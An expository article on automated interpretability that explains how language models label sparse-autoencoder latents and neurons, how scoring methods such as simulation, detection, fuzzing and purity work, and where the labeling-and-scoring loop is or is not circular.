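# Circularity in automated interpretability: when language models both label neural features and grade the labels

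## Neural features and the labels language models write for them

Automated interpretability uses a language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. The same model or a second one then tests each description by using it to guess where in a text the part will be active. The practice is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings. Those workings need explaining because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

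### Activations, neurons and crowded directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. The main list, which runs from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. It has 512 entries per token in Pythia-70M, a small public model common in interpretability experiments. A neuron is one position in the intermediate list that a layer's feed-forward block computes. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as active on a token when its value is above zero.

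One way to understand a network under study, called the subject model, is to pick a neuron, collect the passages that activate it and look for what they have in common. This sometimes works. Barez and colleagues recall studies from the 2010s in which researchers inspected recurrent networks, an older design, by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated things, so no single description fits them.

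The leading explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) adopt it from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, which has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more concepts than that has to give them directions that partly overlap, so activity along one direction registers faintly along others. But if each concept turns up rarely, few are active at once and the interference stays tolerable. On this account, each concept has its own direction, but the directions don't line up with individual neurons, and a neuron looks polysemantic because it contributes to many of them.

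So the unit worth describing could be a neuron, a direction in activation space, or one of the units that the next tool produces. The word "feature" covers all three.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

If superposition is right, the task is to find the directions. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the subject model. Its first half, the encoder, converts an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $c$, whose entries are the latents. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild $x$ from the latents alone. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained,

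$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c.$$

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix $M$ is a direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of those directions, each weighted by the value of its latent. Suppose only three latents are above zero on some token, with values 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4. The reconstruction is then 2.0 times the first direction plus 1.1 times the second plus 0.4 times the third. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the following loss small:

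$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|c\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents by adding up their values, with a weight $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. Training therefore balances accurate reconstruction of the activations against using few latents at a time. Many later designs change the details, and some drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents on each input.

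The compromise loses information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. But the latents were often easier to interpret. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it from the activations mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s", as in "let's". Two others covered apostrophes in words like "they'll" and words like "won't", respectively. By contrast, the entry in the original residual stream that best represented an apostrophe carried different information at different strengths.

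The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder measures only reconstruction and sparsity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, stress that doing well on this objective is separate from recovering any particular structure. Training produces a numbered list of unnamed directions, or latents, and the researcher sets the length of the list in advance. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put the typical size at 16,384 to 262,144 latents. At five minutes per latent, a person working full time would need about eight months to name the smaller set and nearly eleven years to name the larger, and that is for one layer of one model. Studies that rely on human inspection usually stop at around a hundred latents.

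### One latent through the loop

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, illustrate the automated alternative with a single latent.

The researchers first collect examples by running the subject model over ten million tokens of web text and recording where and how strongly each latent is active. For the latent in the illustration, the active passages include the phrases "will return", "a return of responsibility", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Most latents are active on a tiny fraction of tokens. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% were never active in the sample, so there were no examples to label them from.

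The explainer is the language model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a far larger model than the ones under study. It receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and is instructed to say what the passages have in common. For this latent, it produced a label that begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also mentions returns, reversals and shifts of position. Many pipelines give the explainer only the top-activating examples, the passages where the feature is strongest. Paulo and colleagues sampled across a wider range of strengths, and this choice considerably affects the label.

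The scorer, the language model that grades the label, receives the label and a new set of passages, only some of which activate the latent. In the illustration, one passage concerns the need to go back to something, another contains the word "regression", and another is a question about "35% excluding stock". The scorer marks each passage as active or inactive based on the label, and the pipeline compares those marks with the recorded activations. In other versions of the test, the scorer predicts the activation strength on every token, and the pipeline reports the correlation between the predicted and recorded strengths.

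The labels and their scores vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write the labels and published the results for the first five latents in one of their autoencoders, which were in arbitrary order. A score of 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and a label about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object", which could describe many English sentences, scored −0.11.

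### From GPT-2 neurons to a public catalogue

The loop dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 both to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to score the labels. According to *Automated Interpretability*, course notes on the method by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team ran GPT-2 over 50,000 text samples, based each neuron's label on the 20 samples that activated it most strongly, and had GPT-4 simulate the neuron from the label alone.

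OpenAI labelled and scored all 307,200 neurons, with mostly poor results. It reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in three hundred, had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Polysemantic neurons were one suspected cause of the poor results. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did. Even the labels that scored well described only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on what follows. A neuron that is active on full stops would get the same label whether it was preparing a capital letter or counting sentences.

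Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer better units to label than neurons. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues ran the same labeling and scoring loop on SAE latents and compared their average score with those of the network's own dimensions, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The latents scored higher, clearly in the early layers and barely in the last. OpenAI's team had used the score to judge how well a label fit a neuron, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used it as evidence that one way of dividing up the network was better than another.

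The cost of the loop then fell quickly. EleutherAI, the open research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. Applied researchers could now use the loop without building their own. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labels for 540 latents in Llama 3.2 1B that respond to particular languages. The total cost was about $50, of which $5 went to writing the labels and $45 to scoring them.

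Most of these labels are published for others to use. Neuronpedia, the largest public collection, began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Its founder describes its early history in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). At first the site was partly a game in which players wrote labels for neurons and language models scored them. It gathered over 10,000 human labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the site dropped the game and turned to serving researchers, and by March 2025 it held more than 50 million labels. Neuronpedia now hosts autoencoders for models as recent as Gemma 4 and offers a search over 50 million latents and other directions. Users can run a passage through a model to see what becomes active, or match a query against the text of the labels. A researcher who searches the labels for a latent about deception finds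 the ones that an explainer described in similar words and misses any that it described badly.

Benchmarks use these scores systematically to compare autoencoder designs. *SAEBench* (2025), for example, includes automated interpretability among its metrics. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure, in which a single judge model writes a description of a latent from examples and then predicts which held-out passages activate the latent. *CE-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark, set the strength of one of its penalties to agree as closely as possible with existing methods, and it calls the *SAEBench* results "ground truth".

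Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, describe the scores as the main tool for judging how interpretable SAE latents are. They found that the scores varied more with choices inside the pipeline, such as the source of its example text, than with the type of autoencoder under test.

A few models write and score most of the labels, and often one model does both. GPT-4 wrote and scored the labels for GPT-2. van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash in both roles by default. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4 to write labels and GPT-3.5 to score them, but they did so because the test needed token probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface supplied only for GPT-3.5.

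The circularity was visible in the first results. In its summary, OpenAI explained that a score of 0.8 means that, "according to GPT-4", the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Feldhus and Kopf worry that a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at matching patterns and reveal little about the label, and Kim and colleagues now call the whole process "self-referential". The recorded activations come from the subject model, so the process is not entirely circular. But when language models both write the label and decide what it predicts, it is unclear what a high score confirms.

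## How a label is scored: simulation, detection, fuzzing and direct rating

A high score confirms different things depending on the scorer's task. Some tests require the scorer to predict how strongly the feature activates on every token, while others require only a yes or no for each passage. The tests also use different passages. As a result, the same label can pass one test and fail another.

### Simulation

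The oldest test is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. The scorer receives the label and a passage, and predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Let $a_t$ be the recorded activation on token $t$, let $s_t$ be the predicted one, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ be their averages over all the tokens in the test. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

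$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Predictions that rise and fall in exact proportion to the recorded values score 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0. The score depends only on the pattern, so predicting 10 wherever the real value is 7 does not lower it, but predicting activity on the wrong tokens lowers it a lot.

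Most features are inactive on almost all text, so a handful of random passages may contain no activity to predict. OpenAI's team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the passages that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones. Paulo and colleagues describe this mix as standard in later work, but note that it biases the score because the strongest passages are far more common in the test than in ordinary text.

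OpenAI's team used the correlation in place of a more demanding test called ablation scoring, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running and measured how much the model's output changed. According to Atkinson and Feucht, ablation scoring took too much computation for routine use, and the team found the correlation a reasonable proxy.

Most of the simulation scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-2's neurons were poor. The average neuron in layer 10 scored 0.147, even on the generous top-and-random mix. Scores were lower in deeper layers and much lower for larger subject models. They rose slowly as the explainer model got larger, and GPT-4 simulated neurons less well than people did.

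OpenAI reported higher scores when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its own label and then revised the label using the neuron's activations on them. The team got a larger gain by adjusting what was being labeled as well as the label. It started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between labeling each direction and shifting it to fit the simulated activations. These directions scored 0.718 on average, better than about 98.5% of the original neurons.

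One worry was that a label might help the simulator in a way people couldn't follow. Human judges preferred the labels with higher scores, which counts against this. OpenAI reported a smaller problem in August 2023, in a notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The team had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of one of its internal functions. The model behaved much the same, but the activations used for the labels and scores differed from the original model's.

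### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that simulation measures the wrong thing for sparse autoencoders. A typical latent is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so the hard part is identifying those contexts. Once a label does that, predicting the latent's average activation wherever it is active captures most of the variation. They therefore treat a label as a classifier that separates text that activates the latent from text that doesn't.

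Detection is the simplest test of this kind. The scorer receives the label and five passages in random order, with nothing marked in them, and returns a list of five ones and zeros. It doesn't have to say which token activates the feature. In the version that EleutherAI described in July 2024, each feature had 50 active passages, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random inactive ones. A scorer that answered "active" every time would be right on 71% of them. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on the two groups:

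$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here $TP$ and $FN$ count the active passages that the scorer gets right and wrong, and $TN$ and $FP$ do the same for the inactive ones. Answering "active" every time now scores 0.5, which is chance level. Paulo and colleagues later tested each feature on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, so balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy. van der Ben and colleagues instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one, with ties counting half. When the scorer answers only yes or no, this area equals balanced accuracy.

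Fuzzing is named after a software-testing method that feeds programs faulty input. The scorer again receives a label and five passages, but with some tokens in each passage marked. It judges whether every marked token fits the label. EleutherAI's 2024 version used 70 passages per feature, all of which activated the feature. The markers surrounded active tokens in 50 passages and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other 20. The score is again balanced accuracy.

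### Ten passages scored by hand

EleutherAI illustrates the two ways a label can go wrong with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. According to the credits in Bills et al., Leo Gao had earlier found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 and was the first on the team to notice that labels were overly broad.

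Suppose the test has ten passages of ten tokens each, with the invented values below. Every token not in the table has recorded and predicted activations of 0.

| Passage | Contains | Recorded activation on "stop" | Predicted from the broad label | Predicted from the narrow label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "don't stop" | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | "don't stop" | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | "don't stop" | 6 | 10 | 10 |
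| 4 | "won't stop" | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | "won't stop" | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | "bus stop" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | "stop sign" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 8–10 | no "stop" | – | – | – |

In detection, a scorer given the broad label marks passages 1 to 7 as active. It is right on all five active passages and on three of the five inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. With the narrow label, it marks passages 1 to 3. It is right on three of the five active passages and all five inactive ones, which also gives 0.8.

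Simulation separates the two labels. For the broad one, the recorded values add up to 35 over the 100 tokens, the predicted values to 70, and the products of the two to 350. The top of the formula is then 350 − (35 × 70)/100 = 325.5. The sums of squared deviations are 236.75 for the recorded values and 651 for the predicted ones, so

$$\rho = \frac{325.5}{\sqrt{236.75 \times 651}} \approx 0.83.$$

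The same calculation for the narrow label gives 199.5/√(236.75 × 291), or about 0.76.

The gap widens if the test includes only passages where the feature is active, which Paulo and colleagues say is the traditional way to run simulation. On passages 1 to 5 alone, the broad label scores 0.99 and the narrow one 0.75. The feature is active on every "stop" in those passages, so they can't reveal the broad label's mistake. EleutherAI calls simulation biased toward recall because covering the active cases raises a label's score more than covering inactive ones lowers it.

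EleutherAI's version of fuzzing has the same weakness, because the wrongly marked passages also come from text where the feature is active. "Bus stop" never appears, so a careful scorer with the broad label gets everything right. The scorer with the narrow label rejects the correct markings in passages 4 and 5 and so scores 0.8.

Even the tie on detection depends on passages 6 and 7, which were picked to be near misses. Real tests usually draw their inactive passages at random, and few of those will contain "stop". If none did, the broad label would score 1.0 and the narrow one would stay at 0.8. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are weak evidence of precision. It tried replacing them with passages that activate similar latents, but considered that method unfinished because it didn't fully account for latents that are active together.

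### Purity and direct rating

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score labels on several measures at once, one of which they call purity. The scorer receives a label and a set of ordinary passages, some of which activate the feature strongly and some weakly. It rates each passage 0 if the labelled concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly there. The pipeline discards the 1s and ranks the remaining passages by the feature's recorded activation. It then moves a threshold down the ranking and calculates the average precision:

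$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

At each threshold $j$, the precision $p_j$ is the share of passages above the threshold that express the concept, and the recall $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages that are above the threshold. A score near 1 means that the strongest activations occur almost only on the labelled concept.

Detection tests the label as a classifier, with the recorded activations as the truth, whereas purity tests the feature as a classifier, with the scorer's ratings as the truth. Precision in purity therefore measures how much of the feature's activity the label covers, which would count as recall in detection. In the "stop" example, the broad label has a purity of 0.91, because all five active passages contain the word. With the narrow label, the "won't stop" passages count as intrusions, so precision is 1/2 at strength 8, 2/3 at strength 7 and 3/5 at strength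 6, averaging 0.59. A low purity score can therefore mean that a feature is polysemantic or just that its label is too narrow.

Puri and colleagues measure both purity and responsiveness, which compares activations on passages that express the concept with activations on those that don't. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-text labels with a structured language, adopts both measures and also discards the 1s. Both measures missed a faulty label in *FADE*, where a Gemma feature that responded to the expression "under someone's belt" was labeled just "belt". Purity and responsiveness were high because the rated passages mostly matched the label. The fault was found only when a language model wrote new sentences about belts and they failed to activate the feature.

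Labels that score well on simulation can also have poor purity. Puri and colleagues took existing labels for features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and selected the top 10% by simulation score. These labels were barely better than average on responsiveness and worse than average on purity. The explainer that wrote them had been trained on labels optimised for simulation, so the mismatch between the scores may be smaller for other explainers.

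The ratings come from a language model. Puri and colleagues tested whether cheaper models could replace GPT-4o by comparing those models' ratings with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0, 79% of those it rated 2 and only 45% of those it rated 1. Dropping the middle category removes most of the disagreement, but we can't tell from this comparison where GPT-4o was wrong.

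A simpler approach is to have a model grade how well a label fits a passage and use that grade as the score. Anthropic did this in 2024 for features of Claude 3 Sonnet, with a rubric from 0, for a label irrelevant to the whole passage, to 3, for one that cleanly identifies the active text. The judge is shown where the feature is active, so it makes no prediction that could turn out false. If all the passages are active ones, a label also loses no points for covering text that leaves the feature inactive.

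The grade depends heavily on which active passages the judge receives. For example, the label for Anthropic's best-known feature, the Golden Gate Bridge, fits passages where the feature is very strongly active. But *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the label scores "irrelevant" on the rubric for the median passage that activates the feature.

### Costs, and how far the scores agree

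Detection and fuzzing became popular largely because they use fewer tokens than simulation. For 100 passages per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection takes about 17,000 input tokens and simulation about 105,000. The simulation figure assumes that the scorer can read all its predictions at once from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its prompt. Providers of the leading closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so with those models the scorer has to write out a prediction for each token in turn, which takes about 497,000 input tokens and 47,000 output tokens.

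Paulo and colleagues also tried two tests that score a label without asking a model questions about it. In embedding scoring, a small model converts the label and the passages into vectors, and the score reflects whether active passages lie closer to the label than inactive ones. In surprisal scoring, a language model reads each passage once after the real label and once after a filler label, "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should improve the model's predictions more on active passages than on inactive ones.

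The comparison below covers 800 labels for latents in Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the main scorer. The human ratings come from a smaller set of 81 labels, which people graded against about 700 passages. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the labels in the same order.

| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with simulation | Rank correlation with human ratings |
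|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not reported | 0.15 | 0.34 |

These prices probably understate the gap. Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average, which suggests that simulation needs the stronger model. Paulo and colleagues therefore consider it fairer to compare detection by Llama, at $588, with simulation by Claude, which costs at least $31,500, more than fifty times as much.

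Fuzzing scores track simulation scores closely because both methods mostly test whether a label identifies the right tokens. Detection depends more on whether it identifies the right kind of passage. One latent in Gemma had the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the active tokens were usually "is", which the scorer accepted as such a verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection because "is" appears in most passages and the label didn't identify which ones activated the latent. A label can also score well on fuzzing and poorly on simulation. A latent for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because it was easier to recognise a marked link than to predict which part of it would be active.

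Agreement with simulation is a sanity check, and EleutherAI explicitly declined to treat simulation scores as ground truth. The human ratings are more independent, but they measure something close to what the rubric measures. People judged how well a label described a passage, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a full description of the activity. They did not have to predict activity in text they hadn't seen, so the correlations mostly show which scores track a reader's sense of a good fit. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score and add intervention scoring, which grades a label by what happens to the model's output when researchers change the feature.

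Fuzzing agrees best with human ratings, but there are reasons to distrust it. In the July 2024 experiments, EleutherAI found that its scorer failed almost completely on the wrongly marked passages, and suspected that the task was too hard. Two years later, van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash reword each label three times without changing its meaning, and scored every version on the same passages. They measured how stable the scores were with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. Fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27 on the two subject models, and a value below 0.5 counts as poor. Detection reached 0.82 and 0.93, simulation 0.86 and 0.93, and purity 0.65 and 0.85.

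Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that the other scores may be stable partly because the same model reworded the labels and graded them. They define the simulation score over tokens, but in their published prompt they ask the model for one number per text, which is an easier task and closer to detection. For fuzzing, they used about ten strongly active passages per feature, whereas Paulo and colleagues drew 100 from across the activation range. The smaller sample may account for some of the noise.

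## Which parts of the loop are circular and which are not

Researchers use good scores to support three different claims. In each case, the evidence that could refute the claim comes from the subject model, not from the explainer or the scorer.

| Claim | What could show it false |
|---|---|
| The label lets this scorer predict the feature's activations on these passages. | The activations recorded on those passages |
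| The label correctly and fully describes what the feature responds to. | The feature's activations on other text, especially text written to make the label fail |
| The feature is a unit that the network really computes with. | The network's output after researchers change the feature |

An ordinary score uses only the activations recorded on the test passages. It tests the claim about prediction directly, but using it to support the claims about description and computation requires further assumptions.

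### What neither language model can change

Kim and colleagues argue that the process is self-referential, partly because there is no correct description to check a label against. This objection is weaker for simulation, detection and fuzzing, which check the scorer's answers against activations recorded from the subject model. Neither the labeling model nor the scoring model can change those activations.

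Suppose a neuron is active on semicolons and GPT-4 labels it "legal terms". If GPT-4 is also the scorer, it may understand its own label perfectly, but it will still predict activity on "plaintiff", where none was recorded, and miss the semicolons. The score will be low even though the explainer and the scorer agree completely about the label.

Bills and colleagues reported mostly poor scores, which fits this account. If the process were fully circular, GPT-4's labels should have scored much higher when GPT-4 graded them.

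The reply defends only a narrow claim, because the score applies to one scorer and one set of passages. Zhang and Wang (2026) make a similar point in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They treat a label's success on new text as evidence that the feature has a single meaning, but they say this evidence depends on the explainer, the evaluator, the choice of test text and how finely the researcher divides up concepts.

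### Predictions and ratings

Direct rating, such as the 0-to-3 rubric that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, is open to the charge of circularity. The judge is given the recorded activations along with the label, and the pipeline has no recorded answer to compare with the grade. If the judge gives a 3 to a label that deserves a 1, nothing in the data would reveal the error.

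If a feature is active on dates and a judge sees a contract with one date highlighted, the judge could reasonably give both "dates" and "dates in legal documents" a 3, since both labels fit the passage. In a detection test, the scorer instead uses each label to predict whether the feature is active in passages with no highlighting. Any passage for which the two labels lead to different predictions will count against one of them.

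Ratings still carry some information. A judge shown a highlighted date is unlikely to give full marks to the label "names of bridges". But the only available check on a rating is another opinion, from a second model or a person.

Purity falls between prediction and rating. If the scorer misunderstands the concept, its ratings hold the recorded activations to the wrong standard.

Human judgment is the usual check on language models' grades. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, consider human evaluation the gold standard and accept language models as judges only insofar as their judgments correlate strongly with human ones. But using human descriptions as the standard has problems too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares automated descriptions of what a network's components do with descriptions that experts had published.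 The experts' descriptions could be subjective or incomplete, and a language model might match them by remembering the publication or making an informed guess.

### What the recorded activations leave open

The recorded activations determine whether each answer is right, but not which passages are in the test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". In OpenAI's test, the scorer saw five of the neuron's top-activating passages and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron is inactive on "2001".

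Purely random test passages are worse. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set would probably contain neither, so every recorded value would be zero and the label would go untested.

The record also depends on the text that researchers run through the subject model. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of latents in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B were never active, but the share fell to 1% when they used text closer to the autoencoder's training data. Some of the latents that seemed to respond to nothing were inactive only because the first text didn't contain what activates them.

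Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that the explainer and the scorer should be different models. If one model does both jobs, it could write a label in a code that people can't interpret, or use a concept it has misunderstood, and still score well because it reads the label the same way both times. Comparing the predictions with the recorded activations wouldn't reveal this, because the predictions are correct even though the label means something else to a human reader.

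Ordinary vagueness can make a label misleading even when the explainer and scorer share no secret code. Huang and colleagues quote one of GPT-4's labels, "mentions of pizza and related food items", and ask whether it covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". If the explainer and the scorer both take "related" in the pizza label to mean ingredients, and the feature is active on ingredients, the label will score well and mislead anyone who takes it to mean Italian food.

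The scorer may not need the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that on fuzzing tests stored by Neuronpedia, a rule that only checks whether the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. In that case the answers are right and the recorded activations are genuine, but the score is weak evidence about the label.

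### Dates or legal documents

Even with representative passages, a clear label and an attentive scorer, a score may not single out one label. Suppose a feature is active on dates, and the corpus contains dates only in legal text. Legal passages with a date make up 2% of the corpus, legal passages without one make up 1%, and non-legal passages without dates make up the other 97%.

Suppose a detection test uses 100 passages where a feature is active and 100 random passages where it is inactive. A careful scorer given the label "dates" classifies every passage correctly and scores 1.0. Given the label "legal documents", it also classifies all the active passages correctly, but about one of the inactive passages will be a legal text without a date, which it wrongly marks as active, so it scores 0.995. The scorer's ordinary mistakes would hide a difference that small.

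Fuzzing can do better, depending on where the wrong markings are. EleutherAI's 2024 version puts them in passages that activate the feature. Those passages are all legal here, so a scorer that takes "legal documents" literally accepts every marking and scores 0.5. In the stored tests that Chen examined, the wrong markings are in passages where the feature is inactive, and "legal documents" would score about 0.995 again. The stricter 2024 version still doesn't rule out "dates in legal documents". That label scores 1.0 in detection and in both versions of fuzzing, and it ties with "dates" in simulation, because the corpus contains no passage on which the two labels differ.

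| Passage | Found in the corpus? | Predicted from "dates" | Predicted from "legal documents" | Predicted from "dates in legal documents" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause with a date | Yes | Active | Active | Active |
| Contract clause without a date | Yes, but rarely | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Recipe without a date | Yes | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Diary entry with a date | No | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

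A diary entry containing a date can help decide whether a feature's label should be "legal documents", "dates" or "dates in legal documents". A researcher can write one, run it through the subject model and read off the feature's activation. If the feature is active, "legal documents" and "dates in legal documents" are both wrong. If it is inactive, "dates" is too broad, and a contract clause without a date can then distinguish between the other two labels. If every date in the original corpus appears in a legal document, more passages from that corpus would never settle the choice between "dates" and "dates in legal documents", however many the scorer judged.

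In 2023, Bills and colleagues warned that because their labels only described correlations, even high-scoring ones could do very poorly on text unlike the test passages. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that a predictive test can't distinguish a label for what a direction does from a label for something correlated with it. That is true of any fixed set of passages. With dates and legal documents, new text breaks the correlation, but only if someone thinks of the rival label and knows what text to write.

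In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a language-model agent keeps several competing labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 matched passages that shouldn't, runs them all through the subject model, and revises the label where it fails. The agent chooses the test passages, but the subject model determines whether the feature activates on them.

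The agent reports a feature as polysemantic when several labels with different meanings do about equally well. This inference is reliable only if the labels predict different activations on the test passages. If the agent tested the date feature only on contracts and recipes, two labels would do almost equally well, and the agent could wrongly conclude that the feature has two triggers instead of one.

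Huang and colleagues used text written from the label to audit OpenAI's results. They took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers checked these sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. To find what the label missed, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label.

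For some of OpenAI's best labels, an average of 64% of the text that fit a label activated the neuron, and the label covered only 50% of the text that activated it. One of these neurons, labeled "days of the week", was inactive on a sentence about Thursday and active on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The audit also supports the reply to the circularity charge. Huang and colleagues combined the two percentages into an F1 score, which averaged 0.56 for the labels and fell to zero when they paired labels with random neurons. The labels therefore carried information about their neurons, but much less than one would expect from a simulation score of 0.8. Within the sample, simulation scores had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1), although the sample included only scores above 0.8, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

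### Features that may not fit into words

The loop also assumes that an interpretable feature has a meaning someone can state briefly in words. Paulo and Belrose call this a philosophical assumption and reject it. They define a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell which passages activate it, even if they can't put it into words.

Paulo and Belrose's alternative test uses no labels. The evaluator sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the one that doesn't. Paulo and Belrose did the evaluating themselves and succeeded 65% of the time on 56 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The sample is small and not very independent. The result shows that people can recognise a pattern without a label, but not that the pattern would have been hard to label.

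Bills and colleagues note that a neuron might represent a concept that people have no word for, or behave in a way too complex for a short description. Huang and colleagues question the use of natural language because it is vague, and suggest that a programming language or another formal notation might serve better. A formal notation would make labels more exact, but it wouldn't help with a feature whose pattern people can recognise but not define.

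If the assumption is wrong, low scores become harder to interpret. The explainer may have missed a simple pattern, the feature may have no pattern, or the pattern may not fit in a sentence. Kim and colleagues point out that a low score can already reflect faults in either the autoencoder or the explainer. The score alone can't establish whether a feature is a good or bad unit.

### Whether the network uses the feature

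Neither the explainer nor the scorer affects what the features are. Training fixes an autoencoder's features before anyone labels them, and the training loss doesn't reward interpretability. Two latents could therefore split mathematical terms between them arbitrarily and each still have a predictable pattern. Chen notes from earlier work that the usual metrics give good scores even to autoencoders trained on random networks.

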